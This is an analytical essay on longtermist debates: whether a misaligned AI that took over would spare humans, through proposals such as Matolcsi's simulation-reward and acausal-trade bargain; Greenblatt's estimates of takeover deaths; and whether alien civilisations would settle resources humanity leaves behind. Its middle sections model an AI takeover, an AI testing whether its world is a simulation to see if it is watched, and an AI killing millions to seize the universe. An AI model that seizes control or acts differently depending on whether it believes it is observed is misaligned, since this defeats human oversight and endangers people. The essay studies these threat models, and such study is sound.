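Dávid Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), estimates that the nearest alien civilisation spreading through space is probably at least 100 million light years away, since if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. Two civilisations that far apart, expanding towards each other at nearly the speed of light, would meet after about 50 million years. An AI could easily keep scans for that long. It could also keep a living population. Greenblatt thinks that giving humans a whole star a few decades after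 the takeover would take a negligible share of the AI's resources.

A commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that stored copies of humans would appeal to the widest range of buyers. Some aliens might only be curious about us. Others might care about us but prefer an original copy to a population that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. An AI with stored copies could also rebuild a living society for any buyer who wanted one. The commenter thought that even a 10 per cent chance of trade leading to humans straightforwardly surviving was too high.

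Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to humans that the humans considered as bad as death. He expected much of the demand to come from beings who want to give humans what humans want, and keeping people physically alive takes few more resources than scanning them. The commenter doubted that vastly superior minds would see humans that way, arguing that people who wish a tree well don't consult it, and that humans might be more like trees than dogs to the buyers. Neither had any evidence about what aliens want, so both were extrapolating from how humans treat weaker creatures.

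Even a completed sale might not count as survival. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI scans them without their consent, unless they would accept it on reflection, and he agrees that a paused copy is dead too if nobody ever runs it. If an AI scanned and stored people this century, whether they survived could therefore depend on whether a buyer ran the copies fifty million years later.

### Rewards from simulators

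Matolcsi's proposal does not require any aliens to be within reach. It begins with a civilisation that has built an aligned superintelligence and settled a large part of the universe. Rolf Nelson suggested something similar on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom later discussed the idea under the name "anthropic capture".

This civilisation runs many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of them, a misaligned AI takes over. The simulators watch whether it prevents the creation of rival AIs, leaves the humans alone, and alters its own code so that it will never harm them. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real. If it does, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

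Now suppose that a misaligned AI takes over our own world. It can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing humans forfeits one planet if the world is real and gains ten if simulators are watching. If p is the probability that it is in such a simulation, and it simply wants as many planets as possible, it should spare us when

10 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

which holds whenever p is above one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Having bound itself, the AI could go on to take the rest of the universe. In time it would work out that its world was real, but by then it could no longer go back on its commitment.

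Soares had already argued that this kind of trick wouldn't work. Reality contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could run, so an AI could test its world, for example by solving problems that need enormous computation or by seeing how the stock market reacts to its trades. Matolcsi agrees that we couldn't fool a superintelligence with today's technology, but argues that a civilisation with many galaxies could, especially since it could tamper with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. If all else failed, it could surround a real planet with fake stars.

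Soares had also shown that the reward can be too small. If an AI gives humans half the universe and they later give simulated copies of it 1 per cent, it ends up with 51 per cent, whereas it would have kept everything by refusing. Matolcsi avoids this problem by asking for only one planet. The reward also comes from a world where humans succeeded, so the simulators don't need the AI to give them the resources they reward it with.

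Another objection is that the simulators might reward an AI for something else, such as pursuing its own goals efficiently or filling space with corkscrews. Matolcsi accepts that an AI that took all such possibilities seriously might ignore them and do as it pleased. But he thinks a simulation of our century is most likely to interest our descendants or people like them, and he published the proposal partly so that a future AI would find evidence that some humans want to carry it out. A commenter pointed out that victorious AIs could run their own simulations to reassure their younger selves that killing humans was safe. Matolcsi answered that most of the resources go to the reward. Some humans would give far more than a planet to save the Earth, and an AI that wants planets for its own purposes would have no reason to offer more than they would.

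Soares believes a well-designed agent ignores threats, because giving in to them encourages more. Matolcsi says he is making an offer rather than a threat. An AI that refuses still gets a safe retirement, and he would forbid the simulators to create any being that didn't end up glad to exist. This rule also protects the simulated humans. He would prefer to have actors or beings without experiences play the humans, and would otherwise give the simulated humans a pleasant afterlife.

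Even if the offer works, it has little effect on how an AI takes power. Killing millions of people might make the AI more likely to seize the whole universe before a rival does, and that gain would far outweigh losing part of a ten-planet reward. Matolcsi accepts this limit, and also accepts that a capable AI might refuse to give up a real planet for a hypothetical reward.

### Bargains between worlds that never meet

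Soares and several commenters objected that the number of simulations makes no difference. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, cares about the total number it would get by cooperating, not how many copies of itself somebody has run. Matolcsi agreed that this is true of an ideal reasoner, but thought the first AI to take over might reason more crudely, as many people do, and that actual simulations might persuade it.

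Without the simulations, the proposal is acausal trade. A friendly civilisation makes paperclips because it predicts that AIs elsewhere will spare their creators in return. An AI here spares us because it predicts that the friendly civilisation will reward AIs that do so. Neither ever sees the other keep its side. An AI that reasoned only causally would see no point in taking part, since nothing it does can cause the other civilisation to make paperclips. The AI must therefore use something like logical decision theory, and both sides must be good at predicting each other.

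Let q be the share of all the relevant resources that friendly civilisations control, with misaligned AIs controlling the rest. Let f be the fraction of their resources that the friendly civilisations spend on the AIs' goals, and c the fraction that each AI loses by sparing its creators. Taken together, the AIs gain from the arrangement if

q × f > (1 − q) × c.

Matolcsi thinks most of c comes from delay. He cites Ord's calculation that each year about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, become permanently unreachable. Allowing for rival civilisations that might take territory first, he puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. If q is a half, the friendly civilisations then have to give up just over one part in 100 million of what they own. If q is one in a thousand, they have to give up about one part in 100,000, which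 they could still spare. If q is one in a billion, they would have to give up ten times everything they own. In a comment on Matolcsi's post, Greenblatt roughly guessed that naturally evolved life, as opposed to misaligned AI, controls about half of all resources.

Soares doubted that friendly civilisations would want to pay, because they could use the same resources to create happy lives at home without making any paperclips. He also suspected that one big flourishing universe is worth more than two small ones. Matolcsi acknowledged that ten planets for one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, but argued that many people alive today would gladly give up a few distant planets to save their families, and that the scheme needs only a small minority of their descendants to agree. Several commenters pointed out that a promise made now can't bind those descendants, any more than a child's vow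 to spend all his money on comic books binds the adult. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend one part in 100 million of his money on toys.

Survivors elsewhere would also need to know what to pay in. Some AIs might want paperclips and others gold obelisks, and the survivors can't ask the AI that killed us which it preferred. Matolcsi suggests they could simulate the creation of many misaligned AIs and pay for each goal in proportion to how often it arose. Each AI could then expect its goal to get a fair share of the payments.

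The longest argument was about q. Soares and Matolcsi both used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which the universe constantly splits into branches where chance events turn out differently. The obvious rescuers are humans in branches where alignment succeeded. Soares warned that a 20 per cent chance of success doesn't mean that humans succeed in 20 per cent of branches, because we may not know whether our situation leads to success in nearly all branches or failure in nearly all of them. If it would take 75 lucky coin tosses to save us, the surviving branches make up about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total, and the humans in them couldn't buy us a single star with everything they owned.

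Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this far too pessimistic. Which people are born depends on quantum chance, so branches that separated from ours a few decades ago contain different researchers and politicians. If one researcher's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, then a single chance event decades ago matters vastly more than Soares's figure implies. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very probably be enough if they could start fifty years ago, but he wasn't sure about 75 starting today. He also pointed out that humans in branches that split off recently would care about us in particular, but few of them survive if we don't. Humans in older branches survive more often but have many more doomed populations to rescue.

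Even this doesn't make human rescuers rich enough. If they survived in only one branch in ten billion, they would have to spend a hundred times what they own to cover a year's delay under the formula. The scheme would then depend on a kind of insurance pool among many evolved species, in which those that succeed pay for those that fail. Soares thought the premiums would be high, because species that are careless in similar ways would tend to fail together.

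Soares had argued that distant rescuers would waste their resources on imaginary civilisations, since they couldn't tell which ones had really existed. While he and Matolcsi were working out the terms of a bet, Matolcsi persuaded him that rescuers could wait until a real species in their own territory was about to launch a misaligned AI, then make their offer to that AI. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a rescuer's territory would have reason to accept. Soares also conceded that the share of aliens who would help out of obligation is not vanishingly small. But he still expected any future we got from such deals to be weird rather than nice, because others would be bidding for us too.

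### How Greenblatt's numbers fit together

These possibilities account for much of the 85 per cent chance that Greenblatt gives to AIs having at least a small motive to keep humans alive. He allows a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would be too weak to help, which leaves a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) of a motive strong enough to help. Including a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, lowers the 20 per cent to 15 per cent and raises the result to 72 per cent.

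In the other 28 per cent of cases, industrial expansion would threaten most people's lives. Greenblatt lowers this to a 25 per cent chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, because some AIs might not expand quickly. The 25 per cent includes a 15 per cent chance of extinction. He doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. A natural reading is that everyone dies in the 15 per cent of cases where the AI has no motive to spare them, and that some people survive where it has a motive but acts on it badly.

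| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that everyone dies | Chance that a large fraction dies | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% | About 30% |
| AIs that want to kill or transform humans | 4% | 8% | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% | Not given | 25% |

The extinction figures give a total of about 23 per cent. Simply adding them gives 24, but the 5 per cent for the takeover applies only to the 85 per cent of cases in which expansion hasn't killed everyone, so it contributes 4.25 points. Greenblatt rounds the total to 25, which is harmless because the figures are rough guesses.

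His estimate that 35 per cent of people would die even without extinction is also consistent with the table. Leaving out extinction, expansion kills about 14 per cent of people in expectation, or 16 per cent counting only the 85 per cent of cases in which it doesn't kill everyone. By the same method, the takeover kills 21 per cent. If these risks are independent, together they kill about 34 per cent of people. AIs with hostile motives raise this to roughly 35 per cent, which is the figure his overall estimate of about half requires.

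The sums are sound, but they depend on the 85 per cent, which is much harder to check. Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs would care enough by themselves at 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would provide the incentive at about 75 per cent, provided that the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If both provisos held and the two chances were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be 84 per cent, close to his original figure. He acknowledged that they aren't fully independent. If humans turned out not to care about rescuing other humans, both estimates should be lower, because AIs and alien buyers would be less likely to care too.

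As an illustration, if trade instead has only a 10 per cent chance of protecting people, the figure the sceptical commenter thought too high, and the chance of kindness is 35 per cent, then the chance that the AI has some motive is about 40 per cent. The first step of Greenblatt's calculation becomes 0.4 × 0.8, and the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from 68 to 32 per cent.

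The effect on extinction depends on how one interprets the gap between Greenblatt's 25 and 15 per cent. If everyone dies whenever the AI has no motive to spare them, expansion alone causes extinction in 60 per cent of cases and the total rises to about 66 per cent. If extinction instead remains the same proportion of the cases in which people lack adequate protection, the total is about 43 per cent. Both totals are far above Greenblatt's 25 per cent, although the AI is no less kind than he supposed in his later comments and sparing humans takes the same resources. The only change is a guess about the wealth and wishes of beings nobody has observed, and no test of an AI system could show which guess was right.

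Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would cause extinction, or something effectively like it, to about 25 per cent. With his other figures unchanged, the total would be about a third.

### Whether the figure changes any decision

Greenblatt thinks these disagreements should rarely make much difference to what people do. He writes that it probably shouldn't matter much whether someone expects an AI takeover to kill 25 or 90 per cent of people, or puts the chance of literal extinction at 10 or 90 per cent. His reason is that humans would lose control in any case, and the AI would probably make much worse use of the universe than they would have. This is convincing for someone concerned with the long-run future, because any survivors would control almost none of that future.

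For someone who cares mainly about the eight billion people now alive, the number of deaths matters much more. Reducing the probability of takeover by one percentage point saves 20 million lives in expectation if a takeover kills 25 per cent of people, and 72 million if it kills 90 per cent. Either figure would usually give such a person reason to work against takeover, but the 3.6-fold difference can matter when avoiding a takeover means giving up something else.

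Whether to delay advanced AI can depend on how many people a takeover would kill. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year delay would reduce the probability of takeover by one percentage point, and that an aligned AI would prevent half of all deaths as soon as it arrived. About 30 million more people would then die because of the delay. Counting only deaths, the delay would be worthwhile if a takeover killed more than 37.5 per cent of people. Someone who accepted Greenblatt's estimate of 50 per cent should therefore support the delay, while someone who estimated 25 per cent should oppose it. The assumptions about delay are invented, but the gap between these two estimates is well within the range that Greenblatt says should make little difference.

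The same person might also try to make takeovers less deadly. Reducing the share of people killed in a takeover from 50 to 40 per cent would save as many lives as making takeover a fifth less likely. Matolcsi's promise to reward AIs that spare humans aims to do this, and it appeals far more to someone who wants to save the people alive today than to someone who wants to make the universe as valuable as possible.

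But a takeover would also harm the present people who survive it. Suppose someone regards permanent life under an AI's control as half as bad as being killed. A takeover that kills 25 per cent of people is then as bad as killing 62.5 per cent and leaving the others free, and one that kills 90 per cent is as bad as killing 95 per cent. The second is now only about one and a half times as bad as the first, and the year's delay is worthwhile in both cases. Greenblatt's claim can therefore hold even for someone who gives no weight to future generations, if they think losing control would be nearly as bad for the survivors as dying.

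## Whether other civilisations would use the resources we leave, 2021 to 2025

Bostrom's astronomical waste argument assumes that any stars humanity fails to reach will stay unused. If other civilisations would settle most of them anyway, the long-run loss from human extinction is only the difference between what we would have done with those resources and what the others do with them. Other civilisations could therefore weaken the case for preventing extinction, even if nothing they do makes up for the loss of human lives.

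Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) quotes an example MacAskill gave in 2023. MacAskill thought one could reasonably give a 90 per cent chance to another technological species evolving on Earth after us, and the same chance to aliens settling the solar systems we would have settled. If the new species also went to space, and the two chances were independent, those systems would stay empty in only 1 per cent of cases. Ord replied that he thought we were more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect, but he called the alternative quite plausible and worth analysing.

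### The grabby aliens model

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, tried to estimate how common expanding civilisations are. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, prevents rivals from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. Their model has three inputs: how the chance of such a civilisation appearing grows with time, how often they appear overall, and how fast they spread.

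The growth over time depends on the number of "hard steps", evolutionary advances that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs n of them, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six steps, advanced life is 64 times as likely to evolve on a planet that stays habitable twice as long. Medical researchers use the same model for cancer, which typically requires six or seven rare mutations in a cell.

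On a planet that completes all the steps, they tend to be evenly spaced, so the gaps in Earth's history help estimate how many there were. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years into that period, which suggests 12.5 steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. Hanson and colleagues take six as a cautious middle estimate and three to twelve as the plausible range.

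About 95 per cent of stars outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. If their planets are habitable, nearly all advanced life should appear on them in the distant future, which makes humans surprisingly early. Grabby aliens would explain this because they would eventually fill the universe, so any civilisation that arises in unoccupied space must do so before then.

The model estimates how often grabby civilisations appear by treating today's date as a typical date for one to begin, even if our own descendants never become grabby. It estimates how fast they expand from the fact that we see no alien territory, although the model implies that such territory should cover large parts of the sky. The proposed explanation is that grabby civilisations spread at more than half the speed of light. They would arrive so soon after their own light that most of those close enough for us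 to see would already have reached us.

Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waiting times runs from 0.5 to 2.2 billion years. With twelve steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. If humanity died out, these civilisations would keep expanding, but they would arrive too late to use some of the galaxies we could have reached.

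### What an empty sky shows

Other people have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same lack of any sign of aliens. Anders Sandberg's *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, which summarises a 2018 paper he wrote with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, reports a large probability of little or no alien life, even on the optimistic estimates in the existing literature. He thinks the lack of evidence seems paradoxical only to people who are overconfident about how often life and intelligence arise.

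*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that if machine civilisations spread without conspicuous engineering, seeing no frontier in the sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues allow for this. Their model would still work if alien territory looked only subtly different from empty space, but they could no longer use observations of the sky to estimate how fast that territory grows.

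Whether other civilisations would use the resources we leave depends heavily on what we should infer from our own existence. Tristan Cook tested several answers in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all possible observers, so your existence is evidence for worlds that contain many observers like you. Cook then finds it almost certain that many grabby civilisations lie within the region our descendants could affect. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random only from the observers who actually exist, so how typical you are among them matters. On one version of that assumption, he is about 85 per cent confident that the region contains no grabby civilisations.

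The second result contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly made the same assumption. It reverses if it is certain that planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life. Hanson defended the original argument in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*. In the comments on *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Cook conceded that his starting assumptions about the number of hard steps had been naive, but he still thought the deadline was too weak to explain why we are early.

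### How Riché reached 84 per cent

Riché builds on these models. His Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that, when making decisions, we should assume that space-faring civilisations will claim most of the resources humanity could have used, whether or not humanity goes to space. His Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that a space-faring civilisation from Earth would create about as much value per unit of resources as other space-faring civilisations would. If both are true, it matters little in the long run whether humanity settles space.

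Riché's best estimate is that others would recover at least 84 per cent of our resources. He got this figure by measuring areas on a graph Cook had published, which shows how much of humanity's share nobody else would ever reach across many possible worlds. The average was 16 per cent, leaving 84 per cent for others. An earlier model by Lukas Finnveden, which Riché regards as more conservative, gives 64 per cent. In that model, settlers from Earth find only 5 per cent of the reachable universe unclaimed on average, and 36 per cent of that share would otherwise have stayed empty.

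Both figures give extra weight to the worlds where our decisions matter most, so neither is a plain forecast of what will happen around Earth. Riché justifies the weights with evidential decision theory, under which you judge an action by everything you should expect to be true if you take it, including things the action doesn't cause. In a large enough universe, exact copies of you face the same choice on distant planets. They will do whatever you do, so your choice is evidence about theirs. Under causal decision theory, the copies' choices don't count, because nothing you do can affect them.

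Suppose that two kinds of universe are equally likely. The empty kind contains one copy of humanity, which can claim everything within its reach. The crowded kind contains a hundred copies, each of which can claim only a tenth as much. If one died out, others would take 90 per cent of its share.

A causal reasoner weights the two universes by what a single humanity could claim, which is 1 in the empty universe and 0.1 in the crowded one. The crowded universe therefore gets about 9 per cent of the weight, and the average share that others recover is only 8 per cent. An evidential reasoner weights the same two universes by what all the copies of humanity could claim, which is 1 in the empty universe and 10 in the crowded one. This raises the crowded universe's weight to 91 per cent and the average recovery to 82 per cent.

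Riché therefore finds his hypothesis mostly wrong under pure causal decision theory. Other civilisations would then recover at most 50 per cent on Cook's numbers and at most 1 per cent on Finnveden's. But a causal reasoner who accepts the self-indication assumption can't dismiss the higher figures so easily, because that assumption makes the crowded universe in the example a hundred times more probable and so produces the same weights for a different reason.

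The answer also depends on the moral theory. Cook finds that a total utilitarian who reasons non-causally should act as if other grabby civilisations almost certainly exist, with around forty in the region we can affect. An average utilitarian, who cares about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, should usually act as if there are none. Even the total utilitarian should act as if there are none if civilisations that meet are likely enough to fight over everything they own.

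Riché argues that someone torn between the two decision theories should act mostly on the evidential one, because the copies make the stakes so much larger under that theory. This is the least convincing step. It would have people follow a theory because more is at stake under it, however implausible they find it. The exact copies may also exist only if the universe is infinite or close to it.

He lowers the 84 per cent to 79 as a rough allowance for delay. Others might reach our resources billions of years later than we would have, and some stars would burn out in the meantime.

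### What preventing extinction would still be worth

A simplified calculation shows how the two hypotheses work together. Let s be the share of our resources that others would recover, and r the value they would create from each unit, compared with what a civilisation from Earth would create. Preventing extinction then keeps

1 − s × r

of the long-run value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. This ignores delay, conflict between civilisations, and any harm to people alive today.

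| Value others create per unit, compared with ours (r) | Value kept if s = 0.84 | Value kept if s = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (they do as much harm as we would do good) | 1.84 | 1.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | Just below 0 | 0.23 |

Riché guesses that r is between 0.95 and 0.99, and uses 0.9 to be slightly cautious. With s at 0.84, preventing extinction then loses about three-quarters of its long-run value. Elsewhere he puts the possible reduction at 75 to 90 per cent. Even if its value fell by 90 per cent, preventing extinction would still be enormously important by Bostrom's reckoning. But a tenfold reduction could easily change the ranking of two long-run projects competing for the same money. Riché acknowledges that the reasons for protecting people alive now are unaffected.

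The result is very sensitive to r. If others create 80 per cent as much value as we would, instead of 100 per cent, the value kept rises from 0.16 to 0.33. Riché puts r close to one for two reasons. We know very little about how a civilisation's ancestry shapes what it does over billions of years, so he starts by assuming that ours is ordinary. Reaching space may also be so demanding that only rather similar species manage it.

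The evidence for either is thin. Riché quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who points out that we have a sample of one. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to other animals, but they have also committed genocides and built factory farms. Brauner and Grosse-Holz thought that what we value on reflection probably depends partly on human brains and culture. If so, our descendants are more likely than other civilisations to create it.

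The answer may depend on what makes an outcome good. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would find, aliens could find them too. If good outcomes are simply the ones we would endorse, most aliens are likely to aim at something else, and r could be well below one. This creates a difficulty for Maxipok, which relies on good civilisations converging on the best path. If many alien civilisations nearby also converge on it, our own survival matters much less. Defending Maxipok then requires either a convergence that includes all our possible descendants but few aliens, or a universe with few other civilisations.

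### Alignment, given that humanity settles space

Most longtermist work on AI tries to raise the probability that humanity settles space and does so with good values. Riché argues that if his hypotheses hold, it would be better to raise the probability that humanity has good values given that it settles space. He calls this alignment in a broad sense, meaning that the civilisation pursues something like an ideal set of moral values and is able to act on them. This requires good governance as well as technical success.

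In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely futures, an aligned civilisation from Earth settles space in 40, a misaligned AI does in another 40, and nobody from Earth does in the remaining 20. The probability of aligned settlement is 40 per cent, and the probability of alignment given settlement is 50 per cent.

Suppose that better defences against pandemics rescue ten of the last twenty futures, and that these divide evenly between aligned and misaligned settlement. The first probability rises to 45 per cent, but the second stays at 50. Suppose instead that developers train early AIs not to want to settle space, and that this keeps half of the misaligned ones at home. The first probability stays at 40 per cent, but the second rises to 67, because forty of the sixty civilisations that leave Earth are now aligned. If a misaligned AI would create nothing of value, keeping it at home is worthwhile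 only if there are other civilisations that might use the resources well.

Riché calls this second approach "Plan B". He compared the returns to a fixed amount of effort in a simple model with an even chance of alignment. If nobody else would use our resources, work against nuclear and biological extinction is worth 56 per cent as much as raising the chance of alignment given settlement, and Plan B is worth nothing. If others would make up three-quarters of the lost value, the extinction work falls to 14 per cent and Plan B rises to 56 per cent. These figures follow from the model's assumptions, so they are no better supported than s and r. They do show that expecting aliens to use our resources can make Plan B worth doing while greatly reducing the value of extinction work.

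### Why AI takeover is different

The discount doesn't apply straightforwardly to AI takeover. The opening post of *Alien colonization of Earth's impact the the relative importance of reducing different existential risks* observes that a biotechnology disaster would leave our part of the universe for aliens to settle, while a rogue AI would probably keep it. If the AI creates nothing of value, a takeover loses the full value of a human-directed future, however many aliens there are.

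A commenter on that post used Finnveden's model, rounding to 70 per cent the share that aliens would recover. If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's future is as worthless as empty space, preventing the takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. With Riché's 84 per cent, it is about six times as good.

These ratios shrink if aliens are also at risk of AI takeover. A participant in the discussion of Cook's report said that paperclip-making AIs would probably become grabby. Suppose that half of the resources aliens recover go to such worthless machines, and the other half to civilisations as good as a human-directed one. Then r is 0.5, extinction loses 0.58 of the value of a human-directed future, and a takeover is 1.7 times as bad as extinction.

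Not every AI disaster would use up the resources. If an AI destroyed humanity before it could survive without us, the result would resemble a pandemic. Another commenter on the post about alien colonisation thought that many AI catastrophes would be compatible with alien settlement, and warned against being more than 90 per cent confident about any feature of the world afterwards. Overall, though, the possibility that aliens would use the resources makes AI takeover look worse compared with other routes to extinction, as long as the AI's civilisation would be worse than the aliens'.

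### The future we can influence

When Riché posted his hypotheses on the EA Forum in 2025, one commenter found Civ-Similarity implausible because we have some control over what humans do and none over what aliens do. The commenter argued that the best futures are far better than middling ones, and that we can steer only our own civilisation towards them. Riché answered that his hypothesis compares how good we should expect human and alien civilisations to be, not how much we can change them.

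Another commenter argued that if everyone's efforts could make our civilisation much better or much worse, it is arbitrary to assume that an alien one has the same value as ours does at present. The commenter thought we should ask whether our prospects are better or worse than those of a civilisation picked at random. Riché replied that this wouldn't matter much if our efforts could change our civilisation's value by less than about 1 per cent. But if they can change it so little, his alternative target also loses much of its appeal.

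Suppose instead that the effort works, and raises our chance of alignment from 50 per cent to 60 while the aliens' chance stays at 50. A civilisation from Earth is then a fifth better than an alien one, so r falls from 1 to 0.83, and preventing extinction keeps 30 per cent of its value instead of 16. Improving the future and preventing extinction therefore support each other, and the more confident people are that they can improve the future, the less they can discount the value of preventing extinction.

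### Another species on Earth

A new intelligent species from Earth might also use the resources we leave, since Riché notes that the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. The only losses from human extinction would then be the delay and any difference between that species' values and ours. At the rate Ord calculated, a delay of a hundred million years would put about 2 per cent of the reachable universe out of range.

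This possibility does not depend on aliens or on evidential decision theory. The causal reasoner in the earlier example expected others to recover only 8 per cent of our resources. If there is an even chance that a new species settles space after a hundred million years, that figure rises to about 53 per cent.

Whether another technological species would have close to an even chance of evolving after us depends on which evolutionary steps were hard. If the hard steps were early ones, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, the animals that outlive us are already past them. If the step from a clever mammal to a technological species was hard, it would normally take far longer than the Earth has left. We know of only one species that has taken it. The kind of disaster also matters, because a virus that infects only humans would leave all other mammals alive to evolve, whereas an AI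 that burns the biosphere for fuel would not.

Brian Tomasik, whom Riché also quotes, suggests that bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, and chimpanzees or killer whales a much less compassionate one. On balance he expects a species that replaced us to be less compassionate, since humans seem to be outliers. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species must learn to cooperate before it can settle space, but Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule or through loyalty limited to the group. A species descended from other primates would share more of our evolutionary history than an alien species would, which is some reason to expect it to value similar things. But chimpanzees share much of that history too, and Tomasik still thinks their civilisation might have been much less compassionate than ours.

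## Which changes short of extinction would last, 2022 to 2026

Riché would rather make a space-faring civilisation better than make one more likely. As with any attempt to improve the future rather than secure it, this matters in the long run only if the improvement lasts. Many longtermists doubt that it would, because they expect the effects of nearly everything we do, except extinction, to fade, or "wash out", over millions of years.

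### The wash-out objection

Extinction lasts without anyone maintaining it, but a good constitution lasts only if each generation understands it, agrees with it and defends it. History suggests that sooner or later people stop doing so. The Aztec empire lasted about a century, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" twelve years. Beckstead's best examples of lasting influence go back a couple of millennia at most. Even where traces of an ancient reform survive, so much has happened since that nobody at the time could have predicted whether the reform would do good.

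In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill accepts that a change answers this objection only if history could easily have gone the other way, the effect lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and the change alters how good we should expect the distant future to be. The last condition rules out changes whose effects are lasting but unpredictable.

Even slow drift makes the second condition hard to meet. A reform that makes life 1 per cent better, with a 1 per cent chance of being undone each century, would last about 10,000 years on average, far longer than any constitution so far. But if civilisation lasts a billion years, the reform would improve life for only about 1/100,000 of that time.

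### Survival has to last too

Someone who prevents extinction this century also needs the benefit to last, because humanity could still die out in the next one. The philosopher David Thorstad works out the consequences in a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The chance of surviving two centuries is then (1 − r)², the chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding up the value of all future centuries, weighted by the chance of reaching them, gives

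V = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth 999v if the risk is 0.1 per cent per century, but only 4v if it is 20 per cent, which is close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century.

The benefit of reducing the risk in this century alone is smaller still. If r is 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth 5v, which is v for the century itself and 4v for everything after it. Halving the risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which gains 0.5v. If r is 2 per cent, surviving is worth 50v, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by only one percentage point, so the gain is again 0.5v. Removing this century's risk gains v, whatever r is.

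In the simple model at 20 per cent risk, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v, or about as much as humanity achieves in five years. Bostrom, by contrast, concluded that the same reduction is worth a delay of ten million years.

Thorstad tries several ways of making the benefit larger. If the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is still worth only 4.5v. Without any growth, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of v. The benefit is much larger if we live in a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will fall very low if we survive the next few centuries.

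If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after that is worth S, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains roughly

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × S.

The first two terms together give the extra chance of surviving this century, and the third is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when r is 20 per cent.

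| Risk per century after the danger has passed | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far so soon. Greater wisdom and international unity might help, but he sees no reason to expect them to cut risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but safety is a global public good, and each country would rather leave the expense to others. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk this century at only one in 10,000. Most of the one-in-six total risk he estimates comes from engineered pathogens and misaligned AI.

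In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the risks. The omission matters here because an authority that kept extinction risk below 0.1 per cent for a thousand centuries would be by far the most durable institution in history. Anyone who argues that survival is valuable because such an authority would keep the risk low therefore accepts that something other than extinction can last.

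The reply doesn't show that ordinary reforms would last. If the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 per cent, the whole future is worth about 641v, so a permanent 1 per cent improvement would add 6.4v. If there were a 1 per cent chance in each century of someone undoing the improvement, it would add less than 0.6v, compared with 16v for cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth. The value of a reform therefore depends heavily on whether anything could prevent its reversal.

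### A constitution that AI enforces

Past regimes have fallen because their leaders died, their soldiers mutinied, foreigners invaded or new technology changed how people lived. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human.

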